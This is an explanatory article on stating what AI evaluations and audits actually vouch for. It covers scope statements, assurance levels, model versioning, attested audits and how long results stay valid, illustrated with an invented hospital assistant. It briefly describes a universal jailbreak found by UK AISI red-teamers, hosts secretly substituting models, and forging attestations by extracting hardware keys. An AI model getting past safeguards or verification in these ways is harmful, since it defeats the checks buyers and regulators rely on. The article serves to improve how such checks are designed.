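# Stating what an AI evaluation or audit vouches for

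## What does it mean for an evaluation or audit to vouch for something?

An AI evaluation measures what an AI model or system does under particular conditions. In an AI audit, which is usually broader, an outside party examines a company's systems, records and practices, and reports whether the company's claims about them are accurate. Buyers, regulators and the public rely on both because they can rarely examine a system themselves. But no evaluator or auditor examines all of a system. They check some properties directly, accept other facts on someone's word, and leave the rest unexamined. Readers need to know which is which, especially when several companies contributed to the product.

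In an invented case, developer A releases an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights (the numbers that training produced) and run or change them. Evaluator E, an independent testing group, sends the model 500 requests for help with making weapons and reports that the model refused 490. Firm B downloads the model and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on transcripts of nurses interviewing patients. Supplier C licenses B's version, adds instructions and a link to the appointments database, and sells the result to a hospital as an intake assistant. The assistant asks arriving patients about their symptoms and flags the ones who should see a nurse at once. In its brochure, C describes the assistant as "built on a model independently evaluated for safety".

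That is true, because E is independent, E did evaluate the model, and refusing to help with weapons is part of safety. But a hospital manager will think the phrase describes the assistant, and will take "safety" to mean patient safety. E never saw the assistant, and E's test involved no patients, so the brochure gives the manager no reason to think that the assistant recognises a heart attack. B also changed the weights after E had finished, so the brochure does not even establish that the assistant would still refuse E's 500 requests.

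This problem predates AI. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, uses the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element will not give a buyer confidence that the pot is electrically safe, however good the cord is.

### Tests, audits and certificates

Product engineers have a fairly settled vocabulary for this, which Carnahan and Phelps take from ISO/IEC 17000. A test determines one or more characteristics of an object by a specified procedure, and it produces only data. Someone must then review the data, decide whether the object meets the requirements, and issue a statement to that effect, which the standard calls an attestation. An attestation issued by an independent third party is a certification. E's 490 out of 500 is a test result, and someone has to say how many refusals are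 enough before it can count as a pass or a fail.

AI researchers and companies use looser terms, and they disagree about what the terms mean. In the glossary to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), an evaluation is a particular test or measurement, while an assessment is a broader judgment about whether the evidence supports a claim, and may also draw on documents and interviews. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses AI systems or the organisations that run them, and "verification" for confirming a specific claim. It treats an audit as a systematic examination that can include both. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, use "audit" more narrowly, for examining mainly a system's outcomes, usually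 after deployment. Their broader term is "assurance", which also covers how people built the system. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" in this broader sense.

So the bare word "audited" does not tell a reader whether anyone looked past the system's outputs. A usage close to most of these sources would be:

| Word | What the author delivers | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Test | A result from one procedure | 490 refusals in 500 requests |
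| Evaluation | One or more tests, with an account of what they measure | E's report on A's model |
| Assessment | A judgment on whether several kinds of evidence support a claim | The hospital's safety officer weighs E's report, C's logs and interviews with nurses |
| Audit | A systematic, independent examination of systems, records and practices against a standard or a company's claims | An outside firm examines how C tests and updates the assistant |
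| Certification | A third party's statement that the object meets specified requirements | A certifier approves the assistant against a published standard |

Accountants use these words more strictly. Under the framework of the board that writes the international auditing standards (IAASB, 2021), a report that is not an assurance report should avoid using "assurance", "audit" or "review" inappropriately, and should not include any statement that a reader could mistake for an assurance conclusion. C's brochure would probably not meet the second requirement.

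### What was under test, and who tested it

E tested a model, but the hospital is buying a system. Kim and colleagues adopt the OECD's definition of an AI system, a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The model makes the inferences, but other software controls what input it receives and how its answers are used. Engineers call much of that software the harness. It supplies the model with prompts, tools and memory, and retries failed steps. The system also has safeguards, which here include filters, monitors and the model's training to refuse. A checkpoint is one saved version of the model's weights, and a configuration is the exact combination tested, including the checkpoint, settings, tools, harness and safeguards.

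These parts can decide the result. OpenAI gives the example of a model that may finish a long task in a harness that tracks progress and retries failed actions, but never completes it in a simpler harness. Elicitation, the evaluator's effort to draw out a system's best performance, can also decide the result. E tested A's original checkpoint in a plain chat window, and C's configuration differs from that in nearly every part. C's filters may well make its assistant safer than the model E tested, but the assistant could also be less safe, and E's report is not enough to determine which.

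Testing is conventionally classed as first-, second- or third-party, depending on who does it. Standards Portal's *U.S. Conformity Assessment System* describes first-party testing as a manufacturer, supplier or importer testing its own product, and a second party as someone with a user's interest in the object, such as a buyer. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the compilation of US federal rules, defines a third party as a body that neither buyer nor seller controls or influences. Kim and colleagues require less, asking only that assessors come from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which, read literally, would admit a colleague from another department.

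Whether a tester is a first, second or third party depends on what it is testing. E is a third party with respect to A's model. B is a first party when it tests its own derivative model (a model made from another, here by fine-tuning). C is a second party when it tests B's model before licensing it, but a first party when it tests the finished assistant. No third party tested the assistant itself, and "independently" in the brochure applies only to A's model.

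Independent assessors often see less than insiders do. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that companies' statements about themselves draw on inside access but lack credibility, while outside assessors have the opposite problem, and it proposes giving auditors deep access to non-public information. It also argues that an audit of a downstream company (one that modifies, integrates or deploys a model) is fully credible only if somebody has audited the model or data supplied from upstream. But the proposal would cover little of the hospital's chain. It leaves out companies that only deploy models, like C, and only part of it applies to open-weight models like A's. B would count as a developer only if its training significantly extended the capabilities of a model near the state of the art.

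### The parts of an assurance engagement

Accountants have written standards for vouching for other people's statements. Their general standard for subjects other than past accounts, such as a sustainability report or compliance with a law, is ISAE 3000. Accountants in Malaysia follow it as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2015). In an assurance engagement, a practitioner gathers evidence to express a conclusion that is meant to raise other people's confidence in some piece of information. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) lists five elements: a relationship among three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a written report.

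The three parties are the practitioner, the responsible party (who answers for the subject matter) and the intended users (the people the practitioner expects to use the report). *The five elements*, a guide from the English and Welsh accountancy institute ICAEW, adds that at least one intended user must be someone other than the responsible party. In E's case, the responsible party is A, and the intended users are presumably engineers deciding whether to download the model. The hospital manager is not one of them, and E did not choose its tests with an intake desk in mind.

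The subject matter has to be something that people can identify and measure consistently. The refusal behaviour of one checkpoint qualifies, though it is only part of a larger subject. ISAE 3000 permits a report on a part, but the practitioner should consider whether it will meet users' needs and whether the company has more significant areas with worse results that it is not reporting on. The report may also need to make clear that it does not cover the whole subject, which the phrase "evaluated for safety" fails to do.

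Criteria are the benchmarks for the measurement, and the result depends on them more than readers tend to notice. One person measuring customer satisfaction might count complaints resolved to the customer's satisfaction, while another might count repeat purchases within three months, and they could easily reach different conclusions. Under the standard, suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify. "The assistant is safe" therefore has to be made more specific before anyone can vouch for it. "The assistant refers at least 95% of simulated patients with chest pain to a nurse within two questions" is a useful claim because evidence can support or refute it.

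The practitioner must judge both the quantity and the quality of the evidence, and more evidence may not make up for poor quality. Direct observation is generally more reliable than asking. The standard also distinguishes two kinds of engagement that AI reports often conflate, for example by writing "E confirmed a refusal rate of 98%", which could describe either. In a direct engagement, the practitioner does the measuring, as E did with its 500 requests. In an attestation engagement, somebody else measures and the practitioner examines the result, as E would have done if A had run the requests and handed over a spreadsheet.

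The report comes last. It must be in writing and identify, among other things, the subject matter, the criteria, the work behind the conclusion and the level of assurance. A practitioner may use a symbol only if a written report is available alongside it. Under that rule, C could print an "independently evaluated" badge only if E's report supported it and was available to the manager.

### "In our opinion" and "nothing came to our attention"

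The assurance level is how much confidence the conclusion is meant to give, and ISAE 3000 recognises two. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states the conclusion positively: "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law". For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and states the conclusion negatively. The model wording is that, on the basis of the work done, "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a material breach of the law. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels for the same purpose.

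A practitioner who uses the positive form commits to a view about the entity. This is not a guarantee, because practitioners test selectively and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. With the negative form, the practitioner commits mainly to a view about the search, which is that they looked in certain places, with a certain amount of effort, and found nothing that changed their mind. ICAEW explains the difference by sample size. The threshold for a material error is the same in both cases, but the smaller samples used for the negative form can leave more risk of missing one, so the practitioner cannot express the same confidence.

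Suppose the hospital hires its own evaluator, who runs 60 simulated emergencies past the assistant, and the assistant catches every one. An assistant that misses 5% of emergencies would still catch all 60 a little under one time in twenty (0.95 to the power of 60 is about 0.046). If the assistant missed only 1%, the evaluator would need about 300 simulations to make a perfect result equally unlikely. Both figures assume that the simulations resemble real patients. After 60 simulations, the evaluator can fairly report that "nothing came to our attention", but the evidence doesn't support "in our opinion the assistant catches emergencies" unless the criteria tolerate a miss rate of several per cent.

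The negative form is easy to abuse, because an author who hardly looked can also truthfully report finding nothing. ISAE 3000 guards against this in several ways. The work must be enough to raise users' confidence by clearly more than a trivial amount. A practitioner who finds signs of a material error must investigate further. The report must state that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance, and it ordinarily describes the procedures in more detail than a reasonable-assurance report would. A practitioner who set out to give reasonable assurance but could not get enough evidence may not switch to limited assurance for that reason. The phrase gives readers very little assurance if an AI evaluator uses it without taking on these duties. Neither wording covers the future, and a conclusion about a process ordinarily extends only to the end of the period examined.

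### Checked, relied on, not covered

The assurance level indicates how strongly the author stands behind a conclusion, but not which of the underlying facts the author has seen. Those belong in the scope statement, the part of a report that sets out what the author did and did not examine. Three labels are enough to write one. The author has *checked* something if they gathered and examined the evidence. They have *relied on* something if it came from another party, they did not verify it independently, and the conclusion depends on it. Anything else is *not covered*, meaning the report contains no claims about it. Financial auditors have a formal version of this sorting, the carve-out report, which names a supplier's part of a system and excludes it from testing.

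Suppose C writes a proper scope statement for the hospital. C wants to conclude that the assistant refers urgent cases to a nurse, that it retains no patient's identity from B's training data, and that it derives from a model that E evaluated. C has run its own simulations, read E's report and received a letter from B.

| Statement | Label in C's report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant referred 388 of 400 simulated urgent cases, all in English, to a nurse | Checked | C ran the simulations on the finished product and read the transcripts |
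| B removed names and record numbers from the transcripts before training | Relied on | C has B's letter and has not seen the transcripts |
| B started from the same checkpoint that E tested | Relied on | B's letter again |
| A's original model refused 490 of E's 500 weapons requests | Relied on | C read E's report and did not repeat the test |
| The assistant still refuses those requests | Not covered | Nobody has run them since B's fine-tuning |
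| The assistant refers urgent cases equally well when patients write in Spanish | Not covered | C simulated only English-speaking patients |

A fact's label depends partly on who reports it. The weapons result is "checked" in E's own report but "relied on" in C's, and C's repeating it adds no support. "Not covered" implies no judgment, so the assistant may still be excellent in Spanish. A statement is usually "relied on" rather than "not covered" if its being false would undermine the conclusion. If B left the names in, C's conclusion about patients' identities no longer holds. If the assistant fails in Spanish, a conclusion limited to English still holds, but C has to state that limit.

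No author can list everything that a report leaves out. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner giving limited assurance may name some of the procedures that they did not perform but that a reader would ordinarily expect in a fuller engagement. For C, that means naming the tests that the hospital would otherwise assume had been done. The brochure might then read: "E tested the original model's refusal of weapons requests. B has since retrained the model, and nobody has repeated E's test. We tested referral of urgent cases ourselves, in English only."

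## Which version of the system was tested, and how long does the result hold?

In the corrected brochure, C wrote that E had tested "the original model". A hospital engineer who wanted to repeat the test would have to ask which version that was, because A may have uploaded several checkpoints under one name and may run another on its own website with a filter in front of it. E got its 490 refusals from one checkpoint, with one group of settings, in one week, and the model's name doesn't identify any of these.

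### One name, several systems

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, call a name like "GPT-5" a family identifier, because it covers a whole product line. A snapshot identifier refers to one fixed version. Companies also offer aliases, which point to whatever version the company currently recommends. DeepSeek kept the alias "deepseek-chat" available from May 2024 onwards while pointing it to several models in turn, so customers whose software requested that name got new models without changing their code.

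Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that sell access to their own models through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a hosted model. All nine offered dated or versioned identifiers, but only five documented a snapshot that customers could hold fixed, and only two published a list of which snapshot each alias stood for. None gave outsiders a way to trace a response back to the evaluation of the version that produced it. A single rater scored the companies from public documents, so some individual points are open to dispute. The finding that none offered this tracing is probably sound, since the researchers looked for counterexamples and recorded the near misses.

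Even a fixed snapshot may not identify the whole configuration. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a product that combines a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity and what the user asks for. OpenAI keeps training the router on signals such as when users switch models. Once a user reaches a usage limit, smaller "mini" versions take over. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the reasoning model answered 55% correctly without web access, the fast model 46% and the mini reasoning model 22%. Under jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) about non-violent crime, the reasoning model avoided unsafe output 99.5% of the time and the fast model 93.4%. All of these are results for "GPT-5", and they don't show how often the router picks each model.

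OpenAI was fairly careful about this. It labelled every variant, said that the card focused on two of them, and put results for the others in an appendix. It also disclosed that it had not repeated its safety tests for the "pro" setting, which runs the same reasoning model with more parallel computing power, because it considered the existing results "strong proxies". That inference may well be right, and readers can assess it only because OpenAI disclosed it.

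The standing instructions in a system prompt also affect how a system behaves. When GPT-4o became too flattering in 2025, OpenAI rolled back a new version of the model and changed the system prompt of the version that stayed in service, without changing the product's name. Developers can also add or remove tools and filters without changing the weights, and the harness and the number of attempts allowed can change a score.

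Quantization stores each of a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Its effect on performance is hard to predict. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared two sizes of Llama 3 with their 8-bit versions on a set of competition mathematics problems. The small model's score fell from about 20% to 15%, while the large model's stayed at about 36%. An evaluator therefore has to record the precision of the weights, even if it often turns out not to matter.

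### The Llama 4 leaderboard entry

In April 2025 Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second place on LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta had earned that place with an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation, which was not the model people could download. Meta had mentioned the difference, though not prominently. After complaints, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customised model. LMArena then added the released version, which ranked roughly thirty places lower.

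The votes were real, and as far as anyone has shown, the score was a fair measurement of the experimental version. Readers mistakenly applied the score to a different set of weights with nearly the same name. A snapshot identifier next to the ranking would have prevented most of the confusion.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Singh and colleagues that one leading developer tested 27 private variants on one leaderboard and then published the top scorer. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the highest score would be expected to be about two standard errors above that variant's true level by luck. A developer who publishes the best of several results should therefore say how many variants it tested, as well as which one scored highest.

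### Can a customer tell which model is answering?

Customers of a hosted model usually see only text. A host can save money by answering some requests with a smaller or compressed model while charging for the advertised one. Cai and colleagues tried the available ways of catching this, and most of them failed against compression:

- They trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of its compressed version. Accuracy stayed within two percentage points of a coin toss, although earlier researchers had used the same method to tell different model families apart about 98% of the time.
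- They asked models to identify themselves. The models could give a family name and a developer, but hardly ever their size or precision, and a line in the system prompt was often enough to make them claim to be something else.
- They compared benchmark scores, which were mostly too close to separate the two versions. A dishonest host could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.
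- They applied a statistical test that compares a batch of answers from the API with a batch from a trusted copy. It had some success with large models, but when the host replaced only 20% of the answers, it detected the substitution about 5% of the time, which is no better than its false-alarm rate.

Log probabilities (the model's figures for how likely each word was) gave a stronger signal, but many hosts withhold them. Honest hosts' outputs also vary. Even with the randomness in the model's choice of words switched off, no API in the study exactly reproduced a local copy's output on 100 queries, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

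Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, built a test around that inconsistency. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the advertised model over each returned answer and measures how surprising the copy finds it. For each token (a word or part of a word) the auditor takes the surprise, s, and subtracts the surprise that the copy would expect on average at that point, H. The score for the whole answer is the sum of these differences divided by its standard deviation:

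z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

where σ² is the variance of the surprise at each token. Honest differences in settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the auditor picks the one temperature (the setting for randomness) that brings the batch's scores closest to zero overall. A substitute model tends to leave individual answers that still look strange after this adjustment. The auditor counts the answers with z above 3 and flags the host if there are more than honest settings would produce.

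Mei and colleagues tested 26 apparently honest services running two open-weight models, and no service had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. They then simulated cheating by mixing in answers from other models. With 200 requests and a tenth of the answers replaced, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, for less than 16 cents in API charges. It did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform. With long answers, it detected that substitute at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the answers came from it. The test also flagged one service that openly adds its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

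These tests can catch a crude swap, but they can't establish that a host is running the exact checkpoint an evaluator tested. This test also needs the advertised model's weights. Anyone can use it to check a host that claims to serve A's model, but C could use it to check a host of B's model only if B shared the weights.

### Hashes, signatures and attested tests

E can more easily identify what it tested because it has the file. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single weight gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that give the same string. If E includes the hash of the weights in its report, B can hash its own download and compare the two. E should also include hashes of the tokenizer (the component that splits text into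 tokens), the settings file, and any system prompt, since the hash of the weights doesn't cover them.

A digital signature identifies who signed the hash. The signer, A, uses a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with A's public key. E can sign its whole report in the same way, so that C cannot change 490 refusals to 499 undetected. But an evaluator could still report a correct hash and sign the report after running the tests on a different file.

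Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, address that problem with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer whose memory the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The hardware can also sign a statement of what software is running there, which is called attestation. Their procedure works roughly as follows:

1. The protected area starts from a published software image and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement containing the key and hashes of the software.
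2. A and E compare those hashes with the image they have inspected. If they match, A encrypts its weights, and E its test code and questions, so that only the protected area can open them.
3. The software inside hashes the model, the code and the questions, and runs the test.
4. The hardware signs a second statement, which binds those hashes to the score, and the software publishes it in a public log.
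5. When a customer uses the model later, the host loads it into a fresh protected area, where the software stops if the model's hash differs from the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the model, the question and the audit result.

The developer never sees the evaluator's questions, and the evaluator never sees the model's weights. Hiding the weights is unnecessary for an open-weight model, but developers of closed models are unlikely to take part without that protection.

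| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Hash in E's report | The reader's file is, or is not, the one that E names | That E ran its tests on that file, or that a hosted service uses it |
| A's signature on the hash | Someone holding A's key approved that file | That the key was still secret, or that the model behaves well |
| Attested test | This code, with these questions and this model, gave this score | That the test was a good one, or that nobody held back worse results |
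| Attested service | This answer came from the model with that hash | That the score predicts how the model will handle this customer's requests |

The assurance in the first row is limited in two ways. Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit* that a hash identifies a program without guaranteeing anything about what it does, and that a developer can run many attested audits and show only the favourable ones. The remedy is for the buyer or regulator to specify the test in advance instead of accepting whatever certificate they are given.

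The two attested rows also depend on the hardware and its manufacturer. Imamura describes an attack in which researchers with physical access to a machine used equipment costing under a thousand dollars to extract the keys that sign attestations, which would let them forge their own. He recommends that a neutral party host the machine.

Cost was a serious objection in 2025. Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a small Llama model on ordinary processors at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an unprotected graphics processor. Newer chips have removed most of that difference. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that, with the right software and configuration, protected models run almost as well as unprotected ones.

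Schnabl and colleagues had to compress their model to fit it into the protected area. They propose that a developer could attest the compression step and then treat the audit of the compressed copy as approximately valid for the original. The attestation proves that one file came from the other, but not that they behave alike. On a general-knowledge test in their experiment, the compressed copy scored 51.4% and the uncompressed model 58.9%, though the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in.

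Later systems attest more of the configuration. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the signed statement ties the output to the model, the input and the system prompt. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service with a public policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends attestation to fine-tuning, so that the signed statement covers the starting model, the training data and the resulting model. With such a statement, C could compare hashes to check that B started from E's checkpoint, instead of taking B's word for it.

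Trask and colleagues have tried an attested evaluation on a commercial model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside a protected area on Google's cloud, using safety questions that no model had processed before. Google could not see the questions while AVERI had no access to the weights. However, AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, outsiders could not reproduce the individual builds of the operating system, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI therefore relied on Google for part of what the hardware was supposed to prove. It knew about the closed code and accepted the arrangement.

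### When a result expires

A conclusion's validity period is the time, or the set of conditions, for which readers may rely on it. The simplest kind ends on a fixed date. New York City, for example, requires employers who use AI tools in hiring to commission a bias audit, and accepts the result for up to a year.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested whether it is reasonable to rely on an audit result for a year. Language models read a startup pitch and decided whether to invest and how much, while the founder's name and university varied. Facchini ran this audit three times over 13 months, using 248,400 requests in total. A year after the September 2025 audit, the providers had retired two of the four models tested, and a third was no longer available by the route Facchini had used. The fourth was still available under its old identifier and still favoured founders from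 elite universities, but the advantage had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size.

Facchini distinguishes two kinds of drift. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider changes how it is served, such as by altering a filter or a default setting. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name. Either can make an audit that was accurate when published go out of date without any sign in the report or in the model's responses. Broad findings lasted longer than exact ones in this study. All 16 runs, across old and new models, showed some preference for elite universities, so a warning about that preference would have stayed true even though the published figure for its size did not.

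The alternative to a fixed date is to let a change end the conclusion's validity. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends this, proposing that every certification state the model version, safety configuration and deployment pathway it depends on, and that it be downgraded automatically when one of them materially changes. Several changes should end, or at least suspend, a statement about a system:

- A new checkpoint, including a fine-tuned or compressed one. Results about the model's behaviour then need new evidence, although some may turn out to survive fine-tuning.
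- A new tool, data source or permission. If C lets the assistant book appointments as well as look them up, earlier tests did not cover the mistakes it can now make.
- A changed safeguard, system prompt or router. This includes stricter safeguards, since a new filter against drug-related content might block a patient who is trying to report an overdose.
- A new use or a new group of users. This one is easy to miss, because nothing in the system changes and every hash still matches. C did it when it carried E's result over to a hospital.
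- New knowledge about the test, such as a published jailbreak or evidence that the questions had leaked into the training data.

The evaluator rarely has to redo the whole evaluation after an update. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that the evaluator has to revisit only the parts whose object, conditions or assumptions the update changes. If A replaces a filter, E can rerun the same 500 requests and apply the same scoring rules.

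Letting a conclusion expire when the system changes has two weaknesses. Nobody has settled how big a change must be to end the conclusion, and *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that there is no consensus on what should trigger re-certification. Someone also has to notice the change. The providers that Facchini examined promised between zero and six months' notice of changes and retirements, and they missed their own deadlines in both cases that Facchini could check. A sensible clause therefore lists the changes that end the conclusion early and sets a final date in case nobody reports one. For a hosted model, the customer should also rerun a small part of the test periodically.

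A's model is an easier case, because A cannot alter a file that E has already downloaded. E's count of 490 refusals by that file will stay true indefinitely. Its conclusion that the model generally refuses such requests may not, because people keep finding new ways around refusals. E's clause should treat the two differently:

> We tested one checkpoint of A's open-weight model, which we downloaded from A's public page on 9 March 2026. The SHA-256 hash of the weights begins 4b1f90c2, and Annex 1 gives the full hashes of the weights, tokenizer and settings files. We ran the model on our own computers from 10 to 14 March at its published 16-bit precision, with reasoning switched off, a temperature of 0.7, and no system prompt, tools, router or filters. The only safeguard was the model's own training to refuse. We sent each of the 500 requests in version 2.1 of our test set once, and the model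 refused 490. We did not test the version on A's website, any compressed copy, or any model made by training this one further. The count of 490 records what happened that week, so it does not expire. Our conclusion that the model refuses most direct requests of this kind applies only to plain chat with files that match Annex 1, run with the settings above. It no longer applies if anyone adds a tool or changes the system prompt or safeguards. We will withdraw it if we learn of a widely available method that gets around the refusals, or that our requests were in the training data. The conclusion expires on 14 March 2027 unless we renew it. We post renewals and withdrawals on the page where we published this report.

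From this, C could quickly see that E's conclusion doesn't extend to the assistant, whose weights have a different hash. The one-year limit is the weakest part. E chose it by judgment, and Facchini, after three rounds of audits, declined to say how long any result stays valid.

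## How far does a test result reach beyond the test?

A reader of E's clause knows which file E tested and when the conclusion expires, but not how the model would handle a request outside the 500. C has the same problem. Its assistant referred 388 of 400 simulated urgent cases to a nurse, and C would like to write "our assistant recognises medical emergencies", which claims much more than C measured.

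### From a score to a claim

To get from the number to that sentence, C has to support a claim about the 400 conversations, then one about urgent cases of the same kind, then one about the ability to recognise emergencies, and finally one about real patients, with separate evidence for each.

The score is right about the 400 conversations only if C marked them correctly. If a language model did the marking, C should also have a nurse mark a sample and compare the two sets of marks. *Best Practice*, guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends this check. It does not cover how to interpret results, so it is less help with the later steps.

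How C chose these urgent cases determines whether the score extends to others. Suppose C drew them at random from a bank of 5,000 cases that emergency doctors had written. C can then use ordinary sampling theory to estimate that the assistant would refer about 97% of the cases in the bank, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 95% to 98%. If C's engineers had written down the first 400 cases they thought of, C could not make such an estimate.

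For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their items and only 16.0% included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The reviewers give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

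C is most likely to go wrong in the step from a kind of task to a named property. An assistant that sent every patient to a nurse would score 400 out of 400 on C's test without having to recognise any emergencies. So C also has to test the assistant on non-urgent cases and report how many of those it refers. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the question of whether a test measures what it is named for.

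A test is more likely to measure the property it is meant to measure if its scores agree with those from other tests of the same property (convergent validity) and agree less with those from tests of other properties (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats these two criteria as the core of construct validity. C would have convergent evidence if its assistant did well on two separately written sets of emergencies. But if the assistant's misses mostly involved patients with poor spelling, C might be measuring tolerance of typing errors as much as medical judgment.

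Only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity. Most defined the property they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The reviewers judged GSM8K, a well-known benchmark of school mathematics word problems, generally valid for school mathematics, but wanted more clarity where people use it to measure "logical reasoning". Models also score noticeably lower on freshly written questions of the same type, which suggests that some of the original questions had leaked into training data. The review's percentages are somewhat uncertain, because two reviewers reading the same article agreed only moderately often, and the sample leaves out tests that companies publish outside the conferences.

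The last step is from test results to behaviour in use. Real patients may be frightened, stop typing halfway through, or have a parent answering for them. Fewer than 10% of the reviewed benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting.

Developers with many users can test models on cases closer to real use. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details, had the new model rewrite the final reply, and labelled the results automatically. The company acknowledges that usage changes over time and that it cannot fully reconstruct the original contexts. Still, the source of the test items can change the conclusion. On invented requests about hacking, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 followed its policy 97.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 97.3%. On requests taken from real traffic, GPT-5.5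 scored 92.8% and GPT-5.4 96.4%. A reader who saw only the first pair of figures would think the newer model was slightly better. Both sets consist of deliberately difficult cases, so neither gives the failure rate in ordinary use.

C has no such traffic yet. It could run a pilot in which a nurse also sees every patient, and compare the nurse's decisions with the assistant's.

### Three kinds of claim, three kinds of test

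Before they build a test, evaluators also have to decide what kind of claim they want to make. In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim and recommends a different harness for each.

| Claim | Suitable harness | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability under strong elicitation: the system can do tasks of this type | The strongest credible set-up that a capable user would reasonably use, including tools and budget | The harness and tools, the elicitation methods, the budget, tokens, cost and time, and why the set-up is a fair stand-in for the capability claimed |
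| Controlled comparison: system A outperforms system B under the same conditions | The same tasks, scoring and budget for both, with a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen beforehand | The shared set-up, the cost, and its known limitations |
| Safeguard robustness: the safeguards withstand a given kind of attacker | A set-up built to mount the strongest credible attack that such an attacker could manage | The attacker or behaviour assumed, the safeguards tested, the attack strategy, the harness and the effort allowed |

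A test that suits one of these claims can mislead when used to support another. In one series of hacking tests, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) capped models at 2.5 million tokens per task. It says the cap understates what the models can do. It kept the cap to compare models, and because without it the models succeeded too often for the institute to estimate how long a task each could manage. The results can therefore show that one model did better than another under the cap, but not the most that either can do.

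E's 490 refusals come closest to supporting a claim about safeguards, but E tested against about the weakest kind of attacker, someone who asks directly and gives up. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, UK AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method that got harmful answers to every malicious hacking query OpenAI had supplied. They used a custom harness that applied the method again at each turn of a conversation. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from verifying the final version. E's clause was therefore right to mention only direct requests. Saying "the model's safeguards are robust" would imply that E has evidence about determined attackers, which it doesn't.

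OpenAI leaves unresolved one important kind of claim, about what a system tends to do as opposed to what it can do or withstand. C makes this kind of claim. The hospital needs to know how often the assistant sends urgent patients to a nurse on an ordinary day, so C should test with the settings and the single attempt that patients will get.

### Why a capability score is a lower bound

A system that completes a task without cheating can do that task. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or it may have run out of tokens, lost track of earlier steps, or had poor tools. A capability score is therefore a lower bound on what the system can do.

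A test result can depend heavily on the token budget. In UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven models attempted attacks on two simulated computer networks, one attack with 32 steps and the other with 7. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. This improvement required more money for tokens but no extra skill from the person running the attack. With 10 million tokens, the best model completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps. It is accurate to write that the model "completed 9.8 steps on average with 10 million tokens in our harness", but wrong to write that it "can complete about ten steps", because the best single run in the study reached 22.

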